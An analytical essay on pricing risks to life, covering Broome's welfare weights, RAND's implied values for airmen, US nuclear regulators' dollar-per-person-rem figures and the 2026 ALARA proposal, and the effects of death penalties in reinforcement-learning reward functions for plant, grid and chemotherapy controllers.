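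Economists who add up unadjusted payments usually say that the winners from a project could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Broome's counterexample is a rich man in a castle who dislikes the sight of a poor man's hovel at his gate. He would pay enough to make the poor man glad to move to a worse district. If officials move the poor man without paying him, he loses a great deal so that the rich man gets a slightly better view, and the possibility of compensation doesn't make that an improvement. The economist Tibor Scitovsky also proved in 1941 that this compensation test can rank one state of the economy both above and below another.

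The standard reply is to use one average value for everybody, as US agencies do within the United States. This removes the insult, but Broome shows that if the designer adjusts nothing else, it also raises the value of poor people's safety relative to everything else they need. Suppose people in a poor town would give up $3 million of other benefits for each death prevented, and the government spends $9 million per death prevented on their safety. They would rather some of that money were spent on schools or buses.

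Broome's solution is to give each person a weight and multiply all of that person's money values by it. Suppose a plant's richer neighbours have a VSL of $12 million and its poorer ones have a VSL of $3 million. Weights of 0.5 and 2 bring both to $6 million, so the 0.1 expected deaths in the plant decision count as $600,000 whoever dies. If the richer neighbours pay the $1 million cost of the shutdown, it counts as $500,000 and the controller shuts the plant down. If the poorer ones pay it through their electricity bills, it counts as $2 million and the controller keeps the plant running.

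A controller that uses a single value per death and unweighted costs can't make this distinction. It needs information about who bears the costs as well as who is in danger. Even with that information, valuing all lives equally is an approximation. Broome notes that a longer life is better than a shorter one, and he prefers to assume that a year of healthy life is equally good for everyone.

### The value that a budget implies

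The main argument for pricing a risk to life is that nobody can avoid it. A safety budget is finite, so the person in charge eventually turns down a measure that would have prevented a death. If a plant manager buys a filter that costs $5 million per death prevented and rejects a barrier that costs $30 million, his choices imply that he values preventing a death at between $5 million and $30 million.

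Banzhaf traces the argument to a failure at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In 1949 the Air Force asked RAND to plan a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. RAND's analysts used a model to compare more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers, looking for the one that would do the most damage with a fixed amount of money and bomb material. They recommended sending a huge number of cheap propeller planes, many of them decoys, and accepting heavy losses. They had given the crews' lives a weight of zero because they saw no way to quantify them. The generals, many of them former pilots, were furious. The model had other faults too, such as leaving out American bases abroad.

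As a remedy, the RAND economist Jack Hirshleifer proposed in 1950 that the model value an airman's life at the most the Air Force would sacrifice to save him. If it would give up $15,000 of equipment to save an airman whose replacement it could train for $10,000, it values his life above the cost of training. The following year, Hirshleifer and five colleagues wrote that choosing any plan from among those that lose the fewest lives for their cost implies a definite exchange rate between lives and dollars.

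*The value of a life*, an online essay written as a dialogue, adds an argument from consistency. If no single price on a life fits all of a person's choices, she could save more lives by spending the same money differently. Suppose a company spends $20 million on a filter that prevents one death but refuses to buy fire doors at $2 million per death prevented. If enough of its buildings lack fire doors, it could prevent ten deaths by spending the $20 million on doors instead.

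Refusing to name a price for a life doesn't keep money and lives apart. Every choice about safety affects how many people die, and a choice made without considering that effect may kill people for no benefit. But even if a choice implies a certain value for a life, the person choosing may not hold that value. A company that doesn't install fire doors, for example, may never have heard about them, or a different department may have to pay for them.

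In his 1963 dissertation, Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot and student of Schelling's, calculated what the Air Force's decisions implied about the value of a pilot. Its instructions on when to eject from a damaged plane implied a value of at least $270,000. Its spending on an ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber implied a minimum of between $1.17 million and $9 million, depending on the assumptions. These figures are compatible because they are minimums, but neither gives the value that the Air Force held. Carlson also suggested that commanders may have bought the capsule partly to raise morale by showing crews that they mattered.

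The pilots' own choices implied a different value for a life. By Carlson's figures, they accepted about $2,280 a year in hazard pay for an added yearly risk of death of 2.3 to 4.6 in 1,000. Dividing the pay by the risk, as Banzhaf does and Carlson did not, gives $491,000 to $983,000 per life. A designer cannot use the implied-value argument to choose between the pilots' rate and the commanders'.

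The argument also does not justify any particular value. If a company halves its safety budget, its choices imply a lower value for life, and the argument applies equally well to the new budget. Carlson noted that governments had built dams whose construction killed more people than anyone expected the dams to save from floods. Those decisions imply a value for the workers' lives, measured in electricity and irrigated land, but a critic of the dams can accept the calculation and still say that the value was too low.

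The consistency argument also has limits, because it assumes that only money and the number of deaths matter. A regulator who spends more per death prevented on neighbours than on workers, because the neighbours never agreed to the risk, is making an ethical distinction that the argument leaves out. *Public Policy Toward Life Saving (1979)* finds that spending to save as many lives as possible can conflict with spending according to what people would pay. A government that cares about both will sometimes look inconsistent by either standard.

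Some people at RAND thought analysts shouldn't look for a price. In 1960, Charles Hitch and Roland McKean recommended that analysts list the best available plans, with the cost of each in dollars and lives, and leave the choice to the commander. That works for a one-time decision, such as buying a fleet of bombers. But a plant controller may act every second, so somebody has to settle the trade-off in advance by choosing either a penalty or a limit on risk, which also implies a price.

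Schelling's 1968 essay addresses whose value to use. Carlson had mostly looked at what commanders would give up for their men. Schelling asked what a safety measure is worth to "the people who may die", and thought they should have a say in the value of saving them. The VSL starts from the wishes of those in danger, which gives it a better claim to authority than a figure worked out from an old budget. But relying on their wishes also makes the VSL open to the objections about income and ignorance, which don't arise when a commander sets one value for every pilot.

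### A thousand deaths at once

Many people feel that an accident that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 separate deaths. A single value per death leaves out this attitude, known as catastrophe aversion. Kunreuther (1982), in *Risk*, describes it in disputes over liquefied natural gas terminals. In some studies, a site is acceptable if a disaster is unlikely enough, while others are based on the worst case and give little weight to its probability.

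Suppose the designer in the plant decision counts 1,000 deaths at once as twice as bad as 1,000 separate deaths. The break-even value falls from $10 million to $5 million per separate death, so a controller with a VSL of $9 million now shuts the plant down. But if a coal station makes up the lost power, its smoke may cause 0.15 expected deaths, one at a time and in different places, compared with 0.1 from the risk of a nuclear accident. Leaving money aside, the controller still chooses the shutdown, because it counts the 0.1 as 0.2. It accepts more deaths on average to avoid the risk of 1,000 people dying at once.

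Broome rejects this because he holds that the badness of deaths is proportional to their number. A disaster can also empty a town, leave children with no surviving relatives and end public trust in every other reactor. A designer can give those harms their own penalties, and it's then hard to see why each victim's death should count for more because others died the same day.

### Spreading the risk

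A single value per death also does not reflect how the risk is distributed. Ralph Keeney, an American decision analyst, studied this as risk equity. Linnerooth gives an example in Keeney's notation. In one group of ten people, two face a 10% risk of death and the rest face none. In another, four face a 5% risk and the rest face none. Both groups have 0.2 expected deaths, so a planner who counts only expected deaths has no preference about which group to protect, while one who cares about equity may help the two people at higher risk.

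In 1980 Keeney proved that a preference for equity conflicts with catastrophe aversion. Suppose two people have independent chances p and q of dying, and let b(1) and b(2) be the badness of one death and of two. The expected badness is

p(1 − q) × b(1) + q(1 − p) × b(1) + pq × b(2) = (p + q) × b(1) + pq × [b(2) − 2b(1)]

If the total risk p + q stays the same, pq is largest when the two people share the risk equally. Someone who always prefers equal shares must therefore want a larger pq. This requires b(2) to be less than twice b(1), but catastrophe aversion requires it to be more. The conflict arises because sharing the risk creates a chance that both people die. In Linnerooth's example, the chance of more than one death is 1% with two people at risk and 1.4% with four.

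Keeney's result assumes that the risks are independent and that only the number of deaths matters. The first assumption often fails for people living near a plant, because they would tend to die in the same accident. The economist Peter Diamond had already given a reason to doubt the second in 1967, using a pair of threats like Broome's, one to a known person and one to a random person. The random threat seems fairer because everyone has a chance of escaping it, but any penalty based only on the number of deaths is the same for both.

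In 1982 Britain's National Radiological Protection Board preferred spreading a given number of deaths from nuclear plants across the country to concentrating them among the plants' neighbours. It based this on the total payments people would need to accept the risk, which rise faster than the risk itself. Broome calls that reasoning specious because those payments have nothing to do with fairness, though he agrees that spreading the deaths may be fairer. He would weigh fairness separately instead of including it in the value of a death.

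A controller could share a risk among people only if its designer gave it more than a count of deaths. Suppose a plant can release steam through an east stack or a west stack. Each poses the same small risk to the people on its side, but the east stack is slightly cheaper to use. A controller that counts only money and deaths will use the east stack every time. To share the risk, it would have to alternate between the stacks, so its reward would have to depend on a record of past releases as well as the present state of the plant.

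## How nuclear regulators weigh radiation deaths against cost

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts a price on radiation dose and uses it to judge which safety measures are worth their cost. Engineers can estimate how much radiation a release would spread over a population, but the cancers it causes may appear decades later and look like any others. The American unit of dose is the rem, and natural sources give the average American about 0.3 rem a year. If 1,000 people receive 1 rem each, their collective dose is 1,000 person-rem. The NRC's price is

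dollars per person-rem = value of a statistical life × risk of fatal cancer per person-rem

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts a dollar value on each person-rem of radiation dose by multiplying the value of a statistical life by a risk coefficient. In 1995 it multiplied $3 million by 0.00073 to get $2,190, which it rounded to $2,000. *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar Per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy*, issued in February 2022, multiplies $9.0 million by 0.00058 to get about $5,200 in 2014 dollars.

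In *Proposed Revision to NUREG-1530*, McCree (2017), then the NRC's senior staff official, asked the commissioners to approve the change and explained where the newer figures come from. The $9.0 million is the average of the values used by the Department of Transportation ($9.3 million) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ($8.7 million). The 0.00058 is the EPA's estimate for the US population and covers only deaths. The older 0.00073 also covered non-fatal cancers and inherited disorders, which the staff thought should not be multiplied by the value of preventing a death. Using 0.00073 would have made the price about $6,600. Because the new estimate leaves out non-fatal illness, analysts now have to count it separately if it is to be included.

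The accident in the plant decision kills 1,000 people. If all of them die of cancer, the collective dose is about 1.72 million person-rem. A 1 in 10,000 chance of that accident gives an expected dose of 172 person-rem. The NRC values that dose at just under $900,000, so the $1 million shutdown isn't justified.

McCree proposed that analysts update the price every year for inflation and rising incomes. But a rule that the agency proposed in July 2026 still gives $5,200 as an example of a reasonable cost, according to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026). US consumer prices have risen by more than a third since 2014, so adjusting for inflation alone would bring the figure to about $7,000. At that price, the risk in the plant decision costs $1.2 million, and the controller should shut the plant down.

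### Fifty years of interim values

At a 1974 hearing on the radioactive gases and liquids that reactors release in normal operation, regulators found published values from $10 to $980 per person-rem. They saw no consensus and noted that the choice involved "aesthetic, moral, and human values that are difficult to quantify". In 1975 the commission adopted its first price, $1,000 per person-rem, as an interim measure.

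The regulation on routine releases still used $1,000 in 2022, so anyone designing a reactor's waste-treatment system had to use that figure. The same agency used $5,200 for the dose from an accident at the same reactor.

In 1985 the staff decided that the $1,000 price covered all losses outside the plant, including property damage. Ten years later the agency limited the price to health effects and began to estimate property damage separately. The value placed on health therefore rose by more than the increase from $1,000 to $2,000 suggests.

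### The linear no-threshold model

Multiplying a collective dose by a fixed risk makes sense only if the risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose, all the way down to zero, an assumption called the linear no-threshold model. Under this model, the expected number of deaths is 0.58 whether 1,000 people receive 1 rem each or 1 million people receive 0.001 rem each, roughly a day's dose from natural sources. If doses below 0.01 rem were harmless, the expected number of deaths in the larger group would be zero.

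The main evidence that radiation causes cancer comes from people who received high doses, above all the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Low doses are much harder to study. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposed rule of July 2026, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, cites an estimate that 20% of Americans die of solid cancers (those other than blood cancers) without any added dose. By the NRC's coefficient, 1 rem would raise that to about 20.06%. A study would need nearly 4 million people who received the dose, and as many who didn't, for the difference to be twice its standard error. The two groups would also need similar smoking and eating habits. At 10 rem, about 38,000 people in each group would be enough.

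The NRC accepts that cells repair damaged DNA and that the true risk at very low doses could be smaller than the model predicts, or even zero. But it found no alternative that scientists agree on. It cites a 2020 analysis that concluded any threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, well below the 5 rem that a worker may legally receive in a year. In 2021 it had also rejected three petitions to abandon the model, in which the petitioners argued partly that low doses are good for people.

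The linear model is a reasonable policy for setting limits but a weaker basis for counting deaths. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body whose advice most national regulators follow, warned in 2007 against calculating cancer deaths by adding up trivial doses to large populations. An analyst who does this can increase the total by counting people over a wider area. In its regulation on routine releases, the NRC counts people within 50 miles of the reactor. A given dose does the same harm beyond 50 miles, so if the linear model is right, the cut-off leaves out some deaths.

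A radiation dose spread over years seems to do less harm than the same dose received in an instant, as the bomb survivors received theirs, so the Environmental Protection Agency reduced its coefficient for slow exposure. McCree's paper recommends removing that reduction when an accident would deliver the dose quickly. A single price per person-rem is therefore too low for some of the people nearest the plant, and people who receive enough radiation to make them ill within days need a separate calculation.

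### A plant modification

Suppose a plant's owner could install an extra cooling pump for $3 million. Without it, the plant has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of an accident that would expose the surrounding population to 2 million person-rem. The pump would halve that chance, averting an average of 2,000,000 × 1/40,000 = 50 person-rem a year. At $5,200 per person-rem, that is worth $260,000 a year.

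If the plant has 20 years left to run, the pump averts 1,000 person-rem in total and prevents 0.58 expected deaths. The undiscounted benefit is $5.2 million. But the NRC discounts future benefits, and US government guidance has long called for rates of 3% and 7% a year. McCree's staff also recommended testing each result with the price per person-rem 50% lower and 50% higher.

| Price per person-rem | Benefit, no discounting | Benefit at 3% | Benefit at 7% |
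|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 (the 1995 price) | $2.0 million | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| $2,600 (low) | $2.6 million | $1.9 million | $1.4 million |
| $5,200 (central) | $5.2 million | $3.9 million | $2.8 million |
| $7,800 (high) | $7.8 million | $5.8 million | $4.1 million |

At the central price, the $3 million pump is worth buying at a discount rate of 3% but not at 7%. The table leaves out savings from avoiding damage to homes, farmland and the reactor. An NRC analysis would add these separately, and they could easily determine whether the pump is worth buying.

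These figures discount each year's dose to the present but don't account for the delay between a dose and the cancer it causes. If the cancer killed people 20 years after exposure, discounting for that delay would cut the $5,200 to about $2,900 at 3% and $1,300 at 7%.

Many people find it offensive to count a later death for less, since a death in 2060 is as bad for the person who dies as one today. The best argument for doing so is that discounting money but not lives always makes delaying a safety programme look better than starting it, as Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin pointed out in 1983. Each year of delay reduces the programme's discounted cost, while the number of lives it saves stays the same. This is a good reason to treat costs and lives consistently over a plant's working life, but it is less persuasive for buried waste, because at a 7% discount rate a death a century from now counts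 for about 1/870 of a death today, and the people at risk have no part in the decision.

### Public objections to the price

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a draft of the new price in 2015 and received 11 submissions. Its *NRC Response to Public Comments* sets out the objections and the staff's replies.

The draft had used a coefficient of 0.00057 from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which gave $5,100. Jason Schwartz of the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research centre, noticed that this coefficient was supposed to include non-fatal cancers and inherited harm, yet was lower than the Environmental Protection Agency's figure for deaths alone. He started from the agency's figure, added allowances for the other harms, and reached $6,696. The staff agreed that the coefficient had caused confusion and switched to the agency's, but they didn't add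 his allowances.

The nuclear industry's main trade group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, objected that the staff had left uncertainty about the coefficient out of their high and low estimates "for simplicity". The staff replied that they would print the Environmental Protection Agency's 90% interval, which runs from 0.00028 to 0.001. Multiplying the ends of that interval by $9.0 million gives $2,520 and $9,000. The staff's own range of $2,600 to $7,800 ends well below $9,000, even though the $9,000 figure doesn't allow for any uncertainty about the $9.0 million.

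Schwartz also wanted the agency to apply the new price when it reviewed existing rules. The staff agreed, but according to McCree's paper, they won't reopen earlier decisions just because the price has changed. They had argued that whatever raised the price had probably raised the cost of modifying plants too. That may be true of inflation, but inflation explains only part of the rise. At unchanged costs, any measure rejected under the $2,000 price would now pass if its health benefits had come to more than 38% of its cost.

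Several members of the public criticized the method itself. One submission said that the value of a statistical life is "about the value of real people's lives". It compared this to a mass shooting, in which the victims are real whatever their odds of being shot were beforehand. Others complained that the dollar value ignored medical bills and the unpaid work of people who fall ill. They also called it fraudulent to weigh the public's health against a company's costs, and pointed out that researchers had asked people what they would pay for safety, not whether the utility should pay.

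The staff answered that the value comes from small changes in risk and isn't assigned to any individual, that other parts of the analysis cover further costs, and that the remaining points were outside the report's scope. This addressed the medical bills but not the complaint about who pays. That complaint matters because neighbours may demand more money to accept a risk than they would pay to avoid it.

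Some of the criticism was mistaken. Commenters feared that the elderly would count for less, but the NRC uses one value for everybody. They also cited a study of nuclear workers in three countries as evidence that radiation is about ten times as dangerous as official estimates suggest, but that study's published estimate for solid cancers was much closer to the estimate for Japanese atomic bomb survivors.

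### Safety goals and required improvements

The price doesn't apply to every decision. US law requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" of the public, and a federal appeals court held in 1987 that the agency may not consider cost when it decides what that requires. Beyond this minimum, it can order improvements to existing plants, known as backfits, but only if they substantially increase safety and their benefits justify their costs. The NRC uses the price per person-rem mainly to judge whether the benefits justify the costs.

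In a 1986 policy statement, the commission also set safety goals for reactors. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The agency has taken these limits to mean about 5 in 10 million a year for prompt death and 2 in a million a year for fatal cancer.

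An earlier version of the statement, issued for a trial period in 1983, had included the price of $1,000 per person-rem. Some commenters wanted a figure as low as $100. Others said $1,000 was too low but didn't suggest an alternative. The commission dropped the price from the final statement.

The goals and the price can lead to different decisions because the goals concern the average individual. A plant beside a city and an identical plant in a desert could both meet the goals, although an accident at the city plant would kill far more people. A price per person-rem accounts for the number of people exposed, but the agency can't use it to determine when an individual's risk is too high.

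### Filtered vents after Fukushima

In March 2011, operators at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan struggled to release pressure from the reactors' containments, the steel and concrete shells that hold radioactive material in. Three reactor cores melted. Venting a containment can stop it from bursting, but it also releases radioactive material. A filter, often a large tank of water that the gas bubbles through, traps most of it. Several European countries had fitted such filters after the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

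The United States had 31 boiling-water reactors with containments of the Fukushima type or a closely related one. In a November 2012 paper, SECY-12-0157, the NRC staff recommended that the commissioners order filtered vents for all of them. The staff put the cost at about $15 million per reactor, compared with about $2 million for an unfiltered vent that could survive a severe accident. They acknowledged that the benefits they could express in dollars were less than the filters' cost.

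A rough calculation shows why. At the value of $2,000 per person-rem then in force, a $15 million filter would be justified on health grounds alone only if it prevented an expected 7,500 person-rem of public exposure. Suppose a reactor has 25 years left to run and a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of melting its core, or about 1 in 2,000 over its remaining life. The filter would then have to prevent 15 million person-rem in that one accident, enough to cause 8,700 fatal cancers. At $5,200 per person-rem, the requirement would fall to 5.8 million person-rem, which is still very large.

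The staff recommended the filters anyway because of benefits they couldn't put a dollar value on. A containment is the last barrier between a melted core and the public, and the NRC's approach to safety relies on several barriers in case one fails. Operators may also open a vent sooner if they know it has a filter. The staff also doubted that their estimates captured everything that can go wrong in a severe accident.

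That doubt was reasonable. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and five cores had melted in three accidents, or one core for every 2,900 reactor-years. At that rate, the filter would need to avert only about 900,000 person-rem in an accident. The comparison is crude, since no American plant uses Chernobyl's reactor design and few American sites face a tsunami like Fukushima's. But it shows that the answer depends more on the probability of an accident than on the dollar value assigned to a death.

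In March 2013 the commission voted to require vents that could work during a severe accident, but it declined to order filters and told the staff to study them further. It ended that study in August 2015 without requiring filters. By then the staff had calculated that the risk of cancer to people near these plants was already far below the safety goal.

The commissioners had a fair reason to be wary of unpriced benefits, because if these can outweigh any shortfall in dollars, the calculation no longer constrains decisions. But leaving them out counts them as zero, as with the health benefits that the Environmental Protection Agency no longer prices. McCree's paper lists hard-to-quantify costs and benefits among the subjects on which the commission's guidance still needed improvement.

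### Gross disproportion in Britain

British law favours safety when costs and benefits are close. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the courts' interpretation of that phrase goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it. The owner can refuse a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the risk and that sacrifice, with the risk insignificant by comparison.

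An American regulator who wants to impose a backfit must show that the benefit justifies the cost, whereas a British owner who wants to avoid one must show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The $3 million pump, with a benefit of $2.8 million at a 7% discount rate, fails the American test but would be required in Britain because its cost is only slightly above its benefit. In the plant decision, a British operator who valued the risk at $900,000 would have to accept the $1 million shutdown.

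The law doesn't specify how large a disproportion has to be. Britain's Health and Safety Executive told the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor in the 1980s that costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested about twice the benefits where risks were low and about ten times where they were high. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it also doubled the value of preventing a death from cancer, reasoning that people would pay more to avoid dying that way. The basic value was then about £1 million, so an operator whose plant posed a high cancer risk to the public might have had to spend up to £20 million per death prevented.

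Defenders of the margin usually argue that estimates of rare accidents are unreliable and that the owner, who makes the estimates, gains from low ones. People who bear a risk they didn't choose may also deserve extra protection. Critics object that the money could save more lives elsewhere. That objection is strong when the same organisation could actually spend the money on a cheaper measure, but weaker when the money would otherwise go to higher dividends.

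For a controller, a fixed disproportion factor of three has the same effect as tripling the penalty for each death. If the factor rises with the risk, a single penalty can't reproduce it, because the controller also needs data on how much risk each person already faces.

### The proposal to drop ALARA

Since the 1970s the NRC has required its licensees to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). A worker may receive at most 5 rem a year, and a member of the public at most 0.1 rem a year from a licensed site. ALARA requires licensees to make every reasonable effort to keep doses as far below those limits as is practical, taking account of technology, cost and benefit. This follows from the linear model, in which every dose carries some risk, so even a dose within the limit is worth reducing when that can be done cheaply.

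In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump directed the agency to reconsider both ALARA and the linear model, which he said lacked a sound scientific basis. The proposed rule of July 2026 would keep the linear model and the basic dose limits but replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which an employer's duties increase with the expected dose. Zhang reports that workers likely to receive more than 0.1 rem a year would need radiation training, and those likely to receive more than 0.5 rem would need individual monitoring. Sites could also apply case by case for higher limits on public exposure, and some workers could exceed the annual limit under a plan that limited their dose over several years.

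The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argues that ALARA leaves designers unsure what it requires. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), he compares it to a second rule on a road with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. If that rule told drivers to go as slowly as reasonably achievable, they wouldn't know whether it meant 50, 45 or 25. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, calls ALARA "a fair idea" but says that people disagree about what is reasonable and that companies have had to take ever stricter precautions.

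Nieh's comparison with driving helps his case less than it seems to, because most American states do require drivers to go no faster than is reasonable for the conditions, even below the posted limit, and drivers cope with that rule. The agency gives better evidence of a problem when it says that plants differ widely in what they will spend to avoid a person-rem and generally spend well above the agency's own price. One commenter in 2015 said that his project for the Energy Department used $11,000 per person-rem.

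Plants pay for some of that dose reduction to keep skilled workers available, not to prevent cancer. A welder who reaches the dose limit, for example, can't do more radiation work that year. Spending above $5,200 therefore doesn't prove that ALARA has made plants too cautious.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the nuclear industry, told Texas Public Radio that removing ALARA would take away companies' incentive to maintain the practices that have protected workers and the public. The NRC replies that current programmes would still comply and that companies could choose to do more than the rules require. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) adds that the effect may depend on how far ALARA is built into existing licence conditions, contracts and state laws. Lyman's concern seems more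 pressing for new reactors because their designers have no established programme to maintain.

In a press release, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said its dose limits are well below the levels associated with known health effects. This statement is in tension with its decision to keep the linear model. By the agency's own risk coefficient, a worker who receives 5 rem in a year has an added 0.29% chance of dying of cancer, or about 1 in 345. Reducing that worker's dose to 1 rem would be worth $20,800 at the agency's price, and under the linear model this benefit exists even though 5 rem is legal.

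A clear price could also remove much of the ambiguity without removing ALARA. The agency could set the limit of what counts as reasonable at $5,200 per person-rem averted. The proposal goes part of the way, since Zhang reports that licensees could use that figure to show that further protection isn't reasonable. The NRC rejected the simpler option of clarifying what ALARA means because it thought the habit of reducing doses regardless of cost would persist. That prediction may be right, but it concerns how inspectors and companies behave, so the science of low doses can't settle it.

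The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, as McDermott reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026). The NRC's rule was still a proposal when public comments closed on 31 August 2026. Texas Public Radio reported that it could take effect early in 2027.

In its draft analysis, the NRC estimates that the rule would save industry $9.53 million a year and federal and state regulators about $950,000. At the NRC's value of $5,200 per person-rem, the total of about $10.5 million equals the harm from about 2,000 person-rem, or 1.2 expected deaths. If dropping ALARA raised the collective dose to workers at American licensed facilities and people living nearby by more than that each year, the added harm would outweigh the savings.

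## Giving a death a penalty in a reward function

Adding a value per death to a reward function takes one line of code, but the number chosen can cause problems. Some of these arise only when the controller has to learn from experience.

### Official values in the plant decision

In the plant decision, continuing to run the plant causes 0.1 expected deaths, while shutting it down costs $1 million. If the controller uses the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's value of $9.0 million per death, the expected loss from running is $900,000, so it keeps the plant running. With the Environmental Protection Agency's $11.7 million, the expected loss is $1.17 million, so it shuts the plant down.

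The two agencies disagree less than this suggests, because the $9.0 million is in 2014 prices and the $11.7 million is in recent ones. Adjusted for inflation, the $9.0 million is over $12 million, so the controller would choose the shutdown with either agency's value.

A controller can develop the same error over time. Suppose its designer sets the penalty at $11.7 million per death and never updates it, while the plant's costs rise by 3% a year. After ten years the same shutdown costs $1.34 million, and the break-even value is $13.4 million per death. Because this exceeds the penalty, the controller now keeps the plant running, even though nobody decided to give deaths less weight.

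The designer's choice between the two figures affects few decisions. The controller shuts down when the added risk of the accident is above 1 in 9,000 if the figure is $9.0 million, or above 1 in 11,700 if it is $11.7 million. The choice matters only for risks between those thresholds, a narrow range compared with the uncertainty in estimates of rare accidents.

### An infinite penalty

A designer who thinks that no sum of money justifies a death might make the penalty infinite. If shutting down were perfectly safe, the controller would always shut down. But a shutdown can kill people too, for example if a hospital loses power and its backup generator fails. Suppose it carries a 1 in 10 million chance of one death. The expected rewards are then

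keep running: −(1/10,000 × 1,000 × ∞) = −∞

shut down: −$1 million − (1/10,000,000 × ∞) = −∞

Running causes a million times as many expected deaths, but the controller gives both actions the same score. Comparing the scores by subtraction doesn't help, because under the usual standard for computer arithmetic, infinity minus infinity is an error value called "not a number". Many programs break a tie by taking the first action in the list, so the choice could depend on the order in which a programmer typed the options. Zero times infinity is also "not a number" under this standard, so even an action with no chance of killing anyone can end up without a usable score.

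Discounting the future doesn't solve the problem with an infinite penalty either, because a fraction of infinity is still infinite. If every policy has some chance of ever causing a death, every policy has a value of minus infinity.

A very large finite penalty does rank the actions. At $1 trillion per death, the expected loss is $100 billion for running and $1.1 million for shutting down. But the same controller would spend up to $1 billion to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death, when that money could prevent far more deaths elsewhere. Large penalties also cause rounding errors, because many learning programs store numbers to only about seven digits. If the program counts in dollars, a total near −$1 billion can change only in steps of $64, so an extra cost of $10 disappears.

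### Rare accidents and unstable learning

A controller that learns by trial and error has to estimate the loss from an accident by having accidents in a simulator. Suppose it simulates the plant decision 10,000 times, choosing to keep the plant running each time, and averages the losses. The 10,000 runs will include one accident on average, but the number will vary from one set of 10,000 to the next.

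| Accidents in 10,000 trials | Chance | Decision at $9.0 million per death | Decision at $11.7 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | Keep running | Keep running |
| 1 | 37% | Keep running | Shut down |
| 2 or more | 26% | Shut down | Shut down |

If the penalty for a death is $9.0 million, the controller has a 26% chance of learning the wrong decision for its reward function. The chance rises to 37% if the penalty is $11.7 million. The controller would need about 3 million trials to distinguish with reasonable confidence between an expected loss of $900,000 and the $1 million cost of a shutdown. Because a larger penalty doesn't make accidents more frequent, it multiplies the average loss and the error in that average by the same factor.

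Many algorithms estimate the value of each action and move that estimate a small fraction of the way towards each new result. In millions of dollars, the shutdown has a reward of −1 and the accident −9,000. If the fraction is 1%, a single accident moves the estimate for running from 0 to −90, when the correct figure is −0.9. About 450 trials without an accident would bring it back to −1, but the controller now chooses to shut down and may rarely try running again. It therefore underestimates the risk of running before its first accident and overestimates it afterwards. A neural network makes this worse because it uses the same weights to produce its estimates for every situation, so a large correction to one estimate disturbs the others.

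One common remedy is to cap the rewards. Mnih and colleagues (2015), in *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play Atari video games and limited every reward to between −1 and 1, partly to keep corrections small. In the plant decision, this cap would give both the accident and the shutdown a reward of −1, so the controller would accept almost any risk of an accident to avoid shutting down.

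A better remedy is to make accidents more common in the simulator and scale down their losses to match. If accidents happen 1,000 times as often and each counts for a thousandth as much, the average loss stays the same and the controller needs far fewer trials. This still relies on the engineers' estimate of how often accidents happen in the real plant.

Heavy penalties can also teach a controller to cause the failure they were meant to prevent. *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025) warns of this risk in power grid simulations, which end when the grid collapses. Suppose a controller loses 10 points for every hour the grid runs poorly and 50 points if it collapses. With more than five hours left, an immediate collapse gives a better total than continuing. The paper's solution is to keep the reward mostly positive, so that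 the controller gains by keeping the grid running. A designer who keeps negative rewards has to make the final penalty larger than the total losses that a failure would avoid.

### A patient's death in a simulated cancer trial

Designers often choose penalties small enough to learn from, and the exchange rates that result can be surprising. Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning Design for Cancer Clinical Trials*, used a simulated trial to find the best monthly doses of chemotherapy over six months. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but poisons the patient. The reward for a month depends on three things:

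| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| The patient dies | −60 |
| The tumour disappears | +15 |
| The tumour shrinks by at least 0.5 units but remains | +5 |
| The tumour grows by at least 0.5 units | −5 |
| Toxicity falls by at least 0.5 units | +5 |
| Toxicity rises by at least 0.5 units | −5 |

If only one month's reward is counted, one death cancels out four cures. Suppose a treatment kills some patients and removes the tumour in all the others, with no change in toxicity. If it kills fewer than one patient in five, its average reward is above zero, which is the reward for no change. Some people with advanced cancer would accept those odds. The trade-off between side effects and death is harder to defend, because the 5 points for lower toxicity outweigh any risk of death below 1 in 12.

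Over the whole six months, a death reduces the total reward by more than 60 points because the patient also loses any later rewards. That extra loss depends on how well the treatment was going, so the full penalty for a death differs between patients even though the table lists only one number. This harms no one in a simulation, but a hospital that wanted to use the learned doses would need to ask whether its patients agreed with how the reward function weighs death and other outcomes against each other.

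### Crash rates implied by driving rewards

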